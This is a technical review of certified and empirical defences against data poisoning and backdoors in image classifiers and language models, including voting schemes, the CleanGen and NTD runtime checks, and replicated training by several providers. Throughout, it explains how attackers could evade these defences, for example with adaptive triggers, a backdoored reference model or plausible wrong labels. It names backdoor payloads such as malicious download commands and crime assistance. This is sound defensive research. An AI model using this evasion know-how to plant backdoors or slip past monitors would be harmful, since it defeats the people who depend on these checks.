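Handwritten digits are easier to learn, so the training set can be split among many more models. With 60,000 digits split among 3,000 models, each model was right about half the time on average, yet the vote was 93.4% accurate and its median certificate was 509 examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 50 models gave 70.2% accuracy and a median certificate of nine.

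Certificates are larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the images and take labels only from its own part of the data. On the road signs, 400 models trained this way reached 95.8% accuracy, with a median certificate of 176 changed labels. But that guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also pastes stickers onto the training photographs.

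The certificate guarantees that poisoned models would give the same answer as clean ones to the same photograph of a stickered stop sign. To protect against a backdoor, that answer must also be correct, which depends on whether models trained on clean data recognise the sign despite the sticker. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting of this kind covers backdoors if the trigger would have failed without any poisoned training data. The proof therefore assumes non-transferability rather than establishing it.

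### Voting over separate contributors

An attacker who contributes data to a shared project may control thousands of examples, far more than the certificates above allow for. *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (Qiao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts dishonest contributors instead of poisoned examples. If separate groups of contributors each train a model, k dishonest contributors can corrupt at most k models, and the margin condition applies again. But there must be at least 2k + 1 groups, so with equal groups each model learns from at most 1/(2k + 1) of the data, which is a third for one dishonest contributor and a fifth for two.

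Qiao and colleagues got past this limit by letting the groups overlap and using the pattern of the votes. One of their designs has six contributors and three models. Contributors 1 and 2 supply data to models 1 and 2, contributors 3 and 4 to models 1 and 3, and contributors 5 and 6 to models 2 and 3. Each model trains on data from four of the six contributors, instead of the two it would have without overlap.

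In this design, one dishonest contributor corrupts exactly two of the three models. A stop sign with a sticker on it gets two votes for "speed limit" and one for "stop", so a majority vote would be wrong. But the user knows that an attack by one contributor always produces two wrong votes, so when the models split two to one, the user can choose the answer with *one* vote.

Choosing the minority answer works only if the backdoor takes hold in every model that uses the attacker's data, the trigger always produces the same wrong answer, and the honest models are right. Three honest models with independent errors and 95% accuracy would split two to one in favour of the correct answer on 13.5% of inputs, and choosing the minority would get all of those inputs wrong. To deal with this, Qiao and colleagues estimate probabilities from the kinds of error each model usually makes and from how likely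 an attack is. Their method still lost a little accuracy on clean data because some ordinary disagreements looked like attacks, but it gained accuracy from giving each model more data, especially when contributors held very different kinds of data.

An attacker who knows the design might also break the first assumption deliberately. If contributors send separate updates to each model, a dishonest contributor could poison model 1 and send honest updates to model 2. The stickered sign would then get one vote for "speed limit" and two for "stop". Choosing the minority answer would give "speed limit", as the attacker intended, whereas an ordinary majority vote would give "stop".

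Larger designs can handle more attackers. With twelve contributors, two of them dishonest, six models can each learn from half the data instead of a fifth. But if five of the six models answer A and one answers B, there may be two attackers who want A, or one model may have made an ordinary mistake. Because of this ambiguity, Qiao and colleagues conclude that a design meant for two attackers can reliably handle only one in practice. They also prove that the number of models grows exponentially as more contributors join if the share of attackers and the share of data per model stay fixed.

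In their analysis, k is the number of attackers who use the same trigger. A design that tolerates one attacker would therefore still work even if every contributor were dishonest, provided that each used a different trigger and only one trigger appeared at a time. Gao and colleagues made the same point about Microsoft and Google, and here it is part of a theorem.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, proved a related result for federated learning. The server draws many random groups of s participants, called clients, from a total of n, trains a model with each group, and lets the models vote. If m clients are malicious, the share of possible groups that include none of them is C(n − m, s)/C(n, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Every other group might change its vote. If p_A and p_B are the shares of the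 vote for the winner and the runner-up, the result is safe when

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2C(n − m, s)/C(n, s).

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, about 18% of groups include a malicious client, so the winner must lead by about 37% of the votes. Cao and colleagues couldn't train every possible group, so they trained 500 and used statistical bounds to account for the rest. On handwritten digits, they certified that the vote would be correct for 88% of test images whatever the 20 clients did to their data or updates. They also proved that no better bound is possible without assumptions about the training method.

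In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) trained one model per contributor. The user must know who supplied each image, though not who is honest. Each model uses the labels from its own contributor and everyone else's images without labels, so a dishonest contributor's false labels can affect only that contributor's model. With five contributors, an image carrying one trigger should get one vote for the attacker's label and four for the right one. This lead of three just satisfies the margin condition for k = 1, even if three contributors are dishonest, as long as their triggers differ.

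Dawson and colleagues argue for this and test it, but don't prove a bound. They assume that a model trained on stickered images without false labels will treat the stickers as noise. This assumption may fail because a model trained on unlabelled images often generates its own labels. An attacker could put the sticker only on real speed limit signs. Every model might then label those signs correctly and learn to associate the sticker with speed limits, so the attacker would need no false labels.

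Clean accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.0% for one ordinary model to 97.6% for the vote. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 87.3% to 93.4%, and on German road signs from 93.5% to 98.1%. But the voting models used a different network design and training method, so these figures don't isolate the effect of voting.

### Better bounds since 2020

To improve the guarantee for divided data, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several models in a carefully chosen pattern. A poisoned example can then affect more than one vote, but each model has more training data for a given number of votes, and the certificates are often larger.

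There may be little room to improve on this. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting over a divided dataset comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the individual models need as little data as possible to learn. A constant factor can still matter in practice, and later work has found gains by changing how the votes are counted.

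*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of voting between the two leading answers. Suppose that eleven models give five votes to "stop", three to "speed limit" and three to "warning". One corrupted model could create a tie between "stop" and "speed limit". In a run-off, the "warning" models choose between those two, and if their internal scores all favour "stop", it wins by eight votes to three. An attacker could still try to eliminate "stop" in the first round, but would need to corrupt two models.

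The second round needs no extra training, though it slightly lowered clean accuracy because it uses the outputs of models that got the first round wrong. Rezaei and colleagues' best results combined it with averaging 32 models for each part of the data. This certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 test images as correct with 20 training examples added or removed, against 19.9% for Finite Aggregation, which takes a similar amount of computation to train. The second round never added more than 3.7 percentage points to the averaged models' results on that dataset, so most of the improvement came from the averaging.

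Another approach drops the assumption that one poisoned example can completely control a model. That assumption is very pessimistic, since Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 poisoned documents to plant their gibberish backdoor. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many training labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model's vote, and then found the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. If five models agree and each takes 40 changed labels to switch, the attacker must switch three of them, which takes 120 changed labels, whereas the standard certificate would guarantee safety against only two changed labels.

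This method favours dividing the data among fewer models. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered 219 changed labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000. On handwritten digits, it covered 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had better certified accuracy than a vote. The method covers only changed labels, not training images with stickers added, and its calculations for neural networks are exact only when the layers are infinitely wide.

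Text raises a different difficulty, because a language model has far more than ten possible answers. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish between preventing any change to the output and preventing one particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models are choosing an agent's next action. Eight vote to check a balance, seven to send a statement, five to ask the user a question, and none to transfer money. An attacker can change the winner by switching one vote, but has to switch six to make "transfer money" win, or five with a favourable tie-break.

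Ghitu and Wicker tested this on an agent that chooses among software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small language model. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different valid tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model before this training. A response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

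Voting is harder with longer outputs. If the models vote on whole sentences, they may all word the answer differently and leave no clear winner. If they vote one token at a time, each has to wait for the others before continuing. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors among the open problems. All 500 models started from the same base weights, so the certificate protects against poisoning in the 50,000 examples but not against a backdoor in the base model.

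### When the trainer is the attacker

Dawson and colleagues argue that a malicious training company is unrealistic because few people outsource training and a company caught acting maliciously would ruin its reputation. A user who does outsource training and doesn't want to rely on the company's reputation can't use most of the certificates above as they stand.

Levine and Feizi's certificate for their 50 road sign models limits how many votes a poisoned example can change, because the hash function assigns each example to one part of the data and honest training uses that part for only one model. A single cloud provider that trains all 50 models can ignore the hash function and plant the same backdoor in every one, without touching the user's data. Even a unanimous 50-vote lead then proves nothing, because the provider chose every vote. Cao and colleagues' certificate covers malicious updates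 from clients, but it still relies on an honest server to form the groups and combine the updates.

The user can recover a guarantee by dividing the training among several providers and counting every model from a dishonest provider as corrupted. If dishonest providers train d models between them, and an attacker also adds or removes e examples elsewhere, the winner needs a lead of at least

2(d + e) + 1.

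Suppose that five providers each train ten of the 50 road sign models. Levine and Feizi's median certificate of 20 examples means that, for at least half of their test photographs, the vote would have stayed correct if any 20 models had changed their votes. It would therefore have stayed correct for those photographs even if two of the five providers had been dishonest and worked together. This leaves no allowance for poisoned data as well, and the honest models would need the same lead on a photograph with a sticker.

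Mohgaonkar and colleagues' larger certificates don't apply to a dishonest trainer, because they depend on how many labels an attacker must change to switch a model's vote, and a dishonest trainer doesn't have to change any. The assumption that an attacker completely controls each corrupted model may be too pessimistic for poisoned data, but it is accurate for a dishonest trainer.

The user also has to decide how much data to give each trainer. If every trainer receives the whole dataset, each model can be as accurate as possible, and three models can outvote one dishonest trainer. But any poisoned data in it reaches all three. Giving each trainer a different part also guards against poisoned data, but makes each model less accurate. In Levine and Feizi's road sign experiment, the loss of accuracy was small with 50 parts and very large with 100.

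## Experiments that check each input against a second model

A user who can't run several models for a majority vote can check each answer against a single reference model. NTD does this for images, and CleanGen does it for generated text. Both work while the model is in use, whereas other methods compare whole models beforehand.

### How NTD checks a picture

Suppose someone has put a yellow square on a stop sign, and the car's classifier has the matching backdoor. In Li, Ma and colleagues' method, the classifier first labels the sign, in this case as "speed limit". The program then picks a few verified photographs of speed limit signs at random and runs them and the new photograph through the reference model. It measures how similar the new photograph is to the verified ones and raises an alarm if the similarity is too low.

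The reference model is a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists. A general image model may be good enough if its lists for stop signs and speed limit signs are clearly different.

The alarm goes off when the label doesn't fit the picture, and the attacker's aim is to produce such a label. The user therefore doesn't need to guess what the trigger looks like. If a classifier without the backdoor labels the stickered sign "stop", the program compares the sign with verified stop signs, and it should pass despite the sticker.

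### How the user sets the threshold

The program accepts a new picture if its similarity to the verified pictures is at least the threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of harmless pictures it rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of trigger pictures it accepts. A higher threshold stops more triggers but also blocks more harmless pictures.

The user can estimate the false rejection rate from clean pictures alone, so it makes sense to fix that rate in advance. With 1,000 clean pictures and a preset rate of 1%, the threshold goes just above the tenth-lowest similarity. To estimate the false acceptance rate in the same way, the user would need some trigger pictures.

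Li, Ma and colleagues tested the method on faces, traffic signs and animals. For faces, they used the same threshold for every person. At a preset false rejection rate of 1%, the false acceptance rate was about 2%, so the check would stop about 98 of 100 pictures in which a trigger had made the face recognition system name the wrong person.

The check was much weaker for the class "dog", where it wrongly accepted 23.5% of the trigger pictures (the false acceptance rate), possibly because dogs vary a great deal in appearance and some look rather like other animals. An attacker who can choose the target label will prefer a class like this one, so the false acceptance rate for the worst class matters more than the average.

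A false rejection rate of 1% can also be a problem if triggers are rare. Suppose a system checks a million pictures and 100 of them carry a trigger. At the rates for faces, it would block 98 of these and about 10,000 harmless pictures, so only about 1% of the blocked pictures would carry a trigger.

### What the NTD experiment measured

Li, Ma and colleagues didn't train any backdoored models for the 2021 preprint. They assumed that the classifier always gave the attacker's label when the trigger was present, and tested whether the extractor could detect the mismatch. The false acceptance rates therefore mostly measure how well the extractor distinguishes between classes, and are only weak evidence about how often a trigger trained into one model will affect another.

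Assuming that the trigger always works makes the defence look weaker than it is. If a trigger works on a share a of the inputs that carry it, and the check accepts a share f of those, the attack succeeds on a share a × f. With Gu and colleagues' attack success rate of 90.3% and a false acceptance rate of 2%, this would be 1.8%. When the trigger fails, the classifier will usually give the right label, so accepting the picture does no harm.

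The experiment was also easier than real use because Li, Ma and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the check and adapts to it. Such an attacker could choose a target class that looks like the true one. A 30 speed limit sign looks much more like an 80 sign than a stop sign, and in face recognition the attacker could impersonate someone who looks similar.

An attacker could also design the trigger as an adversarial example. It would then activate the backdoor in the classifier and, in ordinary image models, push the picture's features towards those of the target class. This may work even if the defender keeps the choice of extractor private, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

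The journal version by Li, Ma and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2023. Its abstract reports good results on four tasks, instead of three, "against different types of backdoor attacks". This suggests a broader test, possibly with real backdoors, but the abstract gives no error rates and doesn't mention an attacker who adapts to the check. According to the abstract, a reputable company could also supply the extractor, which would make the check easier to set up but would require the user to trust that company.

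The abstract calls non-transferability an "inevitable intrinsic weakness" of all existing backdoor attacks. This is partly a matter of definition, because the claim covers only models that have "not been implanted with the same backdoor". It doesn't apply if the classifier and the extractor are derived from the same backdoored base model.

### How CleanGen checks text

Written answers don't fall into a fixed set of classes, so there are no verified samples to compare them with. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares probabilities instead. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. A trigger makes a backdoored model give very high probabilities to the tokens the attacker wants, while a model without that backdoor usually doesn't.

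For each token that the model in use has chosen, CleanGen calculates a suspicion score:

s = P(token | text so far) / P_ref(token | text so far).

Here P is the probability from the model in use and P_ref is the probability from the reference model. If s is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's own choice, and the model in use continues from there.

One of the paper's attacks makes a model advertise McDonald's. When asked what a polygon is, the backdoored model defined it and then gave the McDonald's logo as an everyday example. The invented probabilities below illustrate how CleanGen would treat two tokens from such an answer.

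| Text so far | Next token | Model in use | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A polygon is a plane" | "figure" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| "such as the logo of" | "McDonald" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 |

CleanGen would keep "figure" and replace "McDonald".

A probability can't be higher than 1, so the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. CleanGen therefore never replaces a token that the reference model gives a probability above 5%, which helps explain several of the method's successes and failures.

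To save time, the model in use writes four tokens before the reference model checks them all in a single pass. If the second token is suspicious, CleanGen replaces it and throws away the third and fourth. Suppose that CleanGen replaces each token with probability q, independently of the others, and that one pass through either model takes the same time. With blocks of k tokens, the time per token compared with an unprotected model is

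(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ).

Li, Xu and colleagues measured q at 0.089. The formula then gives 2.0 for blocks of one token, 1.43 for blocks of four and 2.2 for blocks of twenty. The measured averages were a little lower, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. Blocks of four give the lowest figure because checking every token separately takes many extra passes, while long blocks waste work whenever CleanGen finds a suspicious token near the start.

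### What CleanGen achieved in its authors' tests

Li, Xu and colleagues tested five attacks on models with seven billion parameters. They made the reference model by fine-tuning a Llama base model on 2,000 public examples, 200 of which taught it to avoid harmful answers. They measured the quality of ordinary answers with MT-Bench, a standard set of questions scored out of 10.

| What the attacker wants | Attack success rate | With CleanGen | Quality score | With CleanGen |
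|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| A line that prints "pwned!" in Python code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Help with a robbery, in a two-part conversation | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Help with a crime, in a single question | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

Some other defences also stopped attacks, but they usually lowered the model's quality more than CleanGen did. Removing some of the model's weights and then fine-tuning it reduced the two-part attack's success rate to 2%, the same as CleanGen, but the quality score fell from 6.31 to 4.70.

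A second model helps only if it can override the first. In speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models, a smaller model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When Li, Xu and colleagues used the same two models this way, the attack success rate for the two-part conversation was 85%, because the backdoored model was the one accepting or rejecting tokens.

Some of these attacks don't use an arbitrary trigger like a yellow square. The triggers for the first two are subjects that ordinary users ask about, and the question about polygons doesn't seem to contain a trigger. CleanGen checks only the answer, so it can also catch behaviour that appears without a special trigger. These results therefore don't isolate non-transferability as well as a test with meaningless triggers would.

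### When the reference model has a backdoor as well

A user can rarely be certain that a reference model is clean, so Li, Xu and colleagues tested three backdoored models as references for one another. One inserts "pwned!", one mentions McDonald's, and one helps with a crime in response to a single question. The attack success rate was 0% in four of the six combinations. It was 4% and 5% in the other two, which both used the crime model as the reference.

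This is more direct evidence for non-transferability than the NTD preprint's, because both models had real backdoors. A reference model with its own backdoor was still useful against somebody else's, much as Gao and colleagues had predicted for voting. But the test covered only three backdoors with very different aims, so it doesn't show what happens if two attackers independently choose similar targets, such as two fast-food chains that both want to appear in answers about logos.

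Li, Xu and colleagues left out pairs of models with the same backdoor, because the method assumes that no single attacker has compromised both. If both models gave "McDonald" a probability of 0.9, the score would be 1 and CleanGen would keep the word.

The published results also cover only the backdoor in the model in use. A trigger for the reference model's backdoor could be more dangerous, because CleanGen takes part of the answer from the reference model. The attacker's text could then appear even if the model in use has no backdoor. If such a trigger makes the reference model give the attacker's token a probability of 0.99, all other tokens share the remaining 0.01. Any other token to which the model in use gives a probability of at least 0.2 then gets a score of 20 or more, and CleanGen replaces it, almost certainly with the attacker's token.

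NTD doesn't have this weakness, since its extractor can only accept or reject a label. A backdoored extractor could still block harmless pictures or let a trigger through. A more cautious version of CleanGen would stop the answer at a suspicious token instead of replacing the token, but false alarms would then be much more of a nuisance.

### False alarms when two honest models differ

Li, Xu and colleagues found that CleanGen replaced less than 5% of the tokens in answers to harmless questions. If it replaced even 2% of tokens at random, about 64% of 50-token answers would have at least one replacement. Most of these replacements probably wouldn't matter, because the reference model might use "big" where the other model had used "large", but a detector that raised an alarm at every replacement would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

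Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, turned CleanGen into a detector by generating each answer with and without it, using another language model to compare the meanings, and raising an alarm if the similarity was below 0.4. They tested this on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B with five kinds of trigger, including rare letter strings and text in the style of Shakespeare. The triggers made the models output a command that downloads and runs a malicious program.

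| Questions | Trigger inputs detected | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA (multiple choice, about social situations) | 94.5% | 16.3% |
| UltraChat (general conversation) | 71.0% | 2.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice, about everyday knowledge) | 80.3% | 54.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, the detector blocked more than half of the harmless questions. Wang and colleagues "speculate" that the two models gave very different probabilities on this dataset because they differed in size and were fine-tuned on different data. For example, if the model in use has learned to answer in a set form and the reference model hasn't, the reference model may give a good token a probability of 1%, which is below the 5% limit. CleanGen would then treat that token as it would treat "McDonald". The detector raised the fewest false alarms on UltraChat, the source of most of the examples Li, Xu and colleagues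 used to train their reference model. This would fit the explanation if Wang and colleagues trained theirs similarly.

Wang and colleagues' fuller results suggest another cause as well. They repeated the test with two other target texts, a sentence recommending a link and a piece of web code. With rare letter strings as triggers, the false rejection rate on CommonsenseQA was 51.7% for the malicious command, 15.9% for the link and 1.4% for the web code. The harmless questions contained no trigger, so the target text shouldn't have mattered much. If all three tests used the same reference model, a difference in model size can't explain the variation. Each backdoored model was fine-tuned separately, and small differences between them may have had large effects on the detector. Across all triggers and targets, the average false rejection rate on this dataset was 32.8%.

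The detector also missed many attacks that recommended the link. On UltraChat, it caught between 6.5% and 26.4% of these, depending on the trigger.

These figures apply to Wang and colleagues' detector, which depends on their similarity measure and the cut-off of 0.4. CleanGen alone would have answered the blocked questions, though perhaps wrongly. The detector is also slower, taking 2.42 times as long as the unprotected model, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 1.30 times for CleanGen. Most of this difference probably comes from generating every answer twice, once normally and once with CleanGen, which would take about 2.3 times as long as generating it once normally.

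### Attacks with plausible answers

A malicious command is easy to recognise because it is unrelated to the question, but an attacker may prefer a plausible wrong answer. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) tested CleanGen against both kinds of attack in a model made by combining the weights of several others. CleanGen reduced the attack success rate to 0% when the attacker wanted a fixed text unrelated to the task, but the rate stayed at around 70% on all three tasks when the attacker wanted the model to choose the wrong label.

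This failure isn't surprising when there are only a few possible labels, because CleanGen reliably catches a wrong label only if the reference model is very confident of the right one. Suppose the task is to label a film review positive or negative, and the reference model is 90% sure it is positive. It may then give "negative" a probability of as much as 10%. In that case, even if the backdoored model is completely certain of "negative", the score is only 1/0.1 = 10, and CleanGen keeps the wrong answer. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch this case, but not one in which the reference model is 75% sure.

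Longer answers give the attacker a similar advantage. The reference model calculates each probability from the text so far, including any of the attacker's words that CleanGen has already accepted. After the words "Sure, here is how to", even a reference model without the backdoor may give the rest of a harmful answer a fairly high probability. CleanGen therefore has to catch such an answer near the beginning, where a well-trained reference model would refuse.

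This may partly explain why later results vary so much. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, CleanGen only reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat from 82.4% to 39.3%. Simply removing some of the model's weights reduced it to 20.9%, and the paper's own method reduced it to 9.4%. Li, Xu and colleagues had almost completely stopped two attacks that asked for help with crimes, but their reference model had been trained to avoid harmful answers, and the strength of that training could make a large difference.

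CleanGen did much better in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which tested it on Llama 2 against three attacks. One of them used the emotional style of a message as its trigger. CleanGen cut the attacks' success rates from 90.0%, 98.8% and 99.6% to 0%, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The reference model was clean and suited to the task, and the paper limits its conclusion to users who have such a model and can see the probability of each token.

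CleanGen therefore seems to work very well when the reference model is suitable and the attacker's text stands out. The experiments don't vary these two conditions separately, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Newer methods that do without a second model

Several recent defences, such as ConfGuard, need no reference model because they look for unusual behaviour in the model itself. Wang and colleagues noticed that a backdoored model assigns abnormally high probability to every token when it reproduces the attacker's text, because it has seen that text many times in training. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row have probabilities above 99%. When the attacker's target text was the malicious command, it detected between 97.0% and 99.4% of trigger inputs to the Llama model and blocked between 1.7% and 7.8% of harmless ones. It added almost no delay.

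ConfGuard relies on the attacker wanting the same text every time. An attacker who wants negative answers about a politician can train the model on many differently worded answers, and the long run of near-certain tokens might never appear. A single wrong label is too short for ConfGuard to detect. Harmless answers can also be very predictable. In the worst combination of model, dataset and backdoor, ConfGuard blocked 60.1% of harmless questions.

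*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that works with a single model. It measures how the model's activations change from one layer to the next and compares these changes with those for 200 clean examples. If the overall pattern is unusual enough, the monitor blocks the request before the model writes anything. The user must be able to read the model's activations, which companies that sell access over the internet don't normally allow.

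The monitor reduced average attack success to 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3-8B the average was 4.2%, or 9.4% with a model that Min and colleagues left out because its backdoor also affected answers to clean inputs. CleanGen did better on Llama-3-8B, with an average of 1.3%, but it needed a second model and twice as many GPUs.

The drawback of Min and colleagues' approach was a high false rejection rate. They set their threshold much as NTD does, by choosing a rate in advance and measuring clean examples. They aimed for 10%, but the averages for the four models they tested were between 12.5% and 15.7%. Users of NTD who set the rate at 1% might also see more false alarms than that once the system is in use, because a preset rate is only an estimate.

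*CROW* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, instead repairs the suspect model by fine-tuning it on a small number of clean examples to make its internal activity more consistent from layer to layer. The method needs no reference model and doesn't slow the model down afterwards. The paper describes CleanGen as complementary, since a user could repair a model and still check its answers. However, Min and colleagues' later paper reports that CROW often makes a model's output incoherent.

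Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, may be harder to check in any of these ways. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) looked for the kind of probability signal that CleanGen uses. Tokens the attacker wanted had higher probabilities than other tokens, but the difference was small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did. The paper suggests that the harmful effect can come several steps after the trigger, mixed in with ordinary reasoning and the output of other programs. For example, a command to delete a file may look reasonable at every token if an earlier step has already established that the file should be deleted. This preliminary study measured average probabilities and did not fully test CleanGen with a reference model.

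### Different origins, similar behaviour

The reference model has to come from a different source, so that it doesn't share the backdoor, but it also has to behave like the model in use on ordinary inputs, so that a disagreement is evidence of a trigger. Meeting both requirements is difficult because models behave alike largely when their makers have used similar data, methods and base weights, and these can also give both models the same backdoor.

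CleanGen needs both models to share a tokenizer, which makes this worse. A tokenizer splits a language model's text into tokens. If one model treats "McDonald" as a single token and another splits it into "Mc" and "Donald", CleanGen can't compare their probabilities directly. Multiplying the probabilities of "Mc" and "Donald" would give a figure for the whole word, but CleanGen doesn't do this. Models from competing companies often have different tokenizers, so the user may not be able to pair a model from Microsoft with one from Google, which Gao and colleagues suggested for voting.

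Li, Xu and colleagues made reference models from four base models, two from the first generation of Llama and two from the second. Attack success stayed at 5% or below with all of them. The backdoored models were also derived from Llama, but the attackers had added the backdoors during later fine-tuning, so the reference models did not share them. If somebody had planted a backdoor in the original Llama weights, the reference models could have inherited it too, and CleanGen would have been unlikely to detect it.

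Fine-tuning the reference model for the user's own task might reduce false alarms like those on CommonsenseQA. A small set of examples that the user has written or checked personally would be safer for this than the data that the model in use was trained on, which may contain the poison. Checking only a random sample of a large dataset would probably miss the poisoned documents, because so few are needed to plant a backdoor.

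NTD needs less from its reference model, which only has to separate the classes, but the result for dogs suggests that a general image model may not always do this well enough. A user could improve the reference model by training it on the same animal pictures as the classifier. But if an attacker had put a sticker on some of the cat pictures and labelled them as dogs, the reference model might learn to treat a cat with the sticker as similar to a dog, and the check would then accept the wrong label.

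## Experiments that compare the models returned by several trainers

A run-time check has to catch a trigger when somebody uses it, but a client who hires several trainers can also look for a dishonest one during training. Jia and colleagues call their method for this Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD). With RTTD, the client doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like, and ends up with one model, so there is no second model to run on every input afterwards.

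### How repeated training exposes a dishonest provider

A client who wants a road-sign classifier might have accounts with several cloud providers. The client sends the photographs and the full training recipe to one of them, the primary provider, which does all the training in short stretches. The client downloads the weights after each stretch.

For some stretches, the client also sends the starting weights to all the other providers and asks them to carry out the same steps. Honest providers should return nearly the same model, with small differences because each may shuffle the photographs differently and different chips round numbers differently. A provider planting a backdoor also trains the model on a second task, so its model should lie further from the others.

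The client then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. With sixteen providers, there are 120 pairs. If eight providers are honest, 28 pairs consist of two models from honest providers, and their distances should be small and similar. The other 92 pairs include at least one backdoored model, and their distances should vary widely because each dishonest provider has its own trigger and way of planting it.

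The client doesn't know which pairs consist of two honest providers, but it can sort the 120 distances and find the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance. RTTD treats these as the honest cluster. Each honest provider should have seven distances in this cluster, one to each of the other honest providers. To check this, the client applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers and gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same source. If this probability, the p-value, is below 0.01, the client flags the provider as dishonest.

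The client has to assume a minimum number of honest providers to know how many distances to look for. The honest providers don't have to be a majority, because dishonest providers who don't collude produce models that differ from one another as well as from the honest providers' models, so they don't form a cluster of their own.

### How to measure the distance between two models

Comparing two models by their weights can be misleading. Rearranging the neurons in a layer along with their connections makes the weights look very different, but the network gives exactly the same answers. Two models with very similar weights can also behave differently. Comparing the models' answers to a few ordinary test pictures avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on which pictures the client chooses.

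Jia and colleagues mostly used a measure called Zest, which compares the parts of a picture that affect each model's answers. Zest divides a photograph of a stop sign, for example, into segments such as the lettering, the red border and the sky. It blanks out a random selection of segments many times, recording the model's answer each time. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the answer from which segments were visible. Each coefficient shows how much one segment counts towards a label.

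Zest repeats this for other photographs and joins all the coefficients into one list, the model's signature. The distance between two models is the cosine distance between their signatures, which is zero when the lists are proportional. According to *Bad Citrus* (2022), Zest by default uses 128 reference photographs with 1,000 variants of each, so a signature requires 128,000 answers from the model. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes Zest as a way to find pirated models. A small distance is suspicious in that use, unlike in RTTD, which treats a large distance as suspicious.

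None of the reference pictures needs to contain the trigger. The method relies on backdoor training also changing how the model treats ordinary pictures, even when its accuracy on them hardly changes. There is no proof that this always happens, but the experiments support it. Jia and colleagues varied the strength of one backdoor that had an almost invisible trigger, and the backdoored models stayed far from the honest ones even when the trigger worked no better than chance. So the distance Zest measures seems to depend more on the altered training than on the strength of the backdoor. Zest might therefore also flag a provider who made an innocent but serious mistake with the recipe.

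### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues used 16 models to represent 16 providers. Eight were trained honestly. The other eight each had a different backdoor, with triggers that included a small white square, a white stripe, a slight warping of the whole image and a reduced range of colours. In the standard set-up, each provider trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 2,000 steps from a checkpoint halfway through its training. The distances between honest models all fell into one narrow band, while the distances involving a backdoored model were spread over a wide range.

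The 15 runs used various datasets and training settings, and each produced a judgement on all 16 providers, for a total of 240. Only one judgement was wrong (99.6% accuracy), a false alarm about an honest provider with a p-value of 0.002. All the dishonest providers had p-values below 0.001, so a stricter threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the error, but it is easy to find such a threshold after seeing the results. The 16 judgements in each run also depend on the same set of distances, so the evidence amounts to 15 experiments rather than 240.

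Some runs started from weights that already contained a backdoor. RTTD correctly cleared the honest providers who continued training from those weights. A clean result therefore applies only to the part of training that the client checked. RTTD can't detect a shared compromise that comes from the base weights or the client's own photographs.

It also worked less well at the beginning of training, when accuracy fell to 74.0%. A new network starts from random weights, and the first few batches of pictures can change it in quite different ways, so even honest trainers' models diverge. Raising the learning rate tenfold later in training had a similar effect. Jia and colleagues don't consider the early weakness serious, because a backdoor planted at the start may fade as training continues, as they confirmed for their CIFAR-10 classifier. Early backdoors may be less likely to fade in language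 models, since the one that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted in the first stage of training survived all the later stages.

A smaller test used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. Three of the five providers were honest. One dishonest provider used a few special words as its trigger, and the other used a particular sentence structure. RTTD classified all five providers correctly. This suggests that the approach can work on text as well as images, but it is a single test with only five providers.

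### Attackers who know about the comparison

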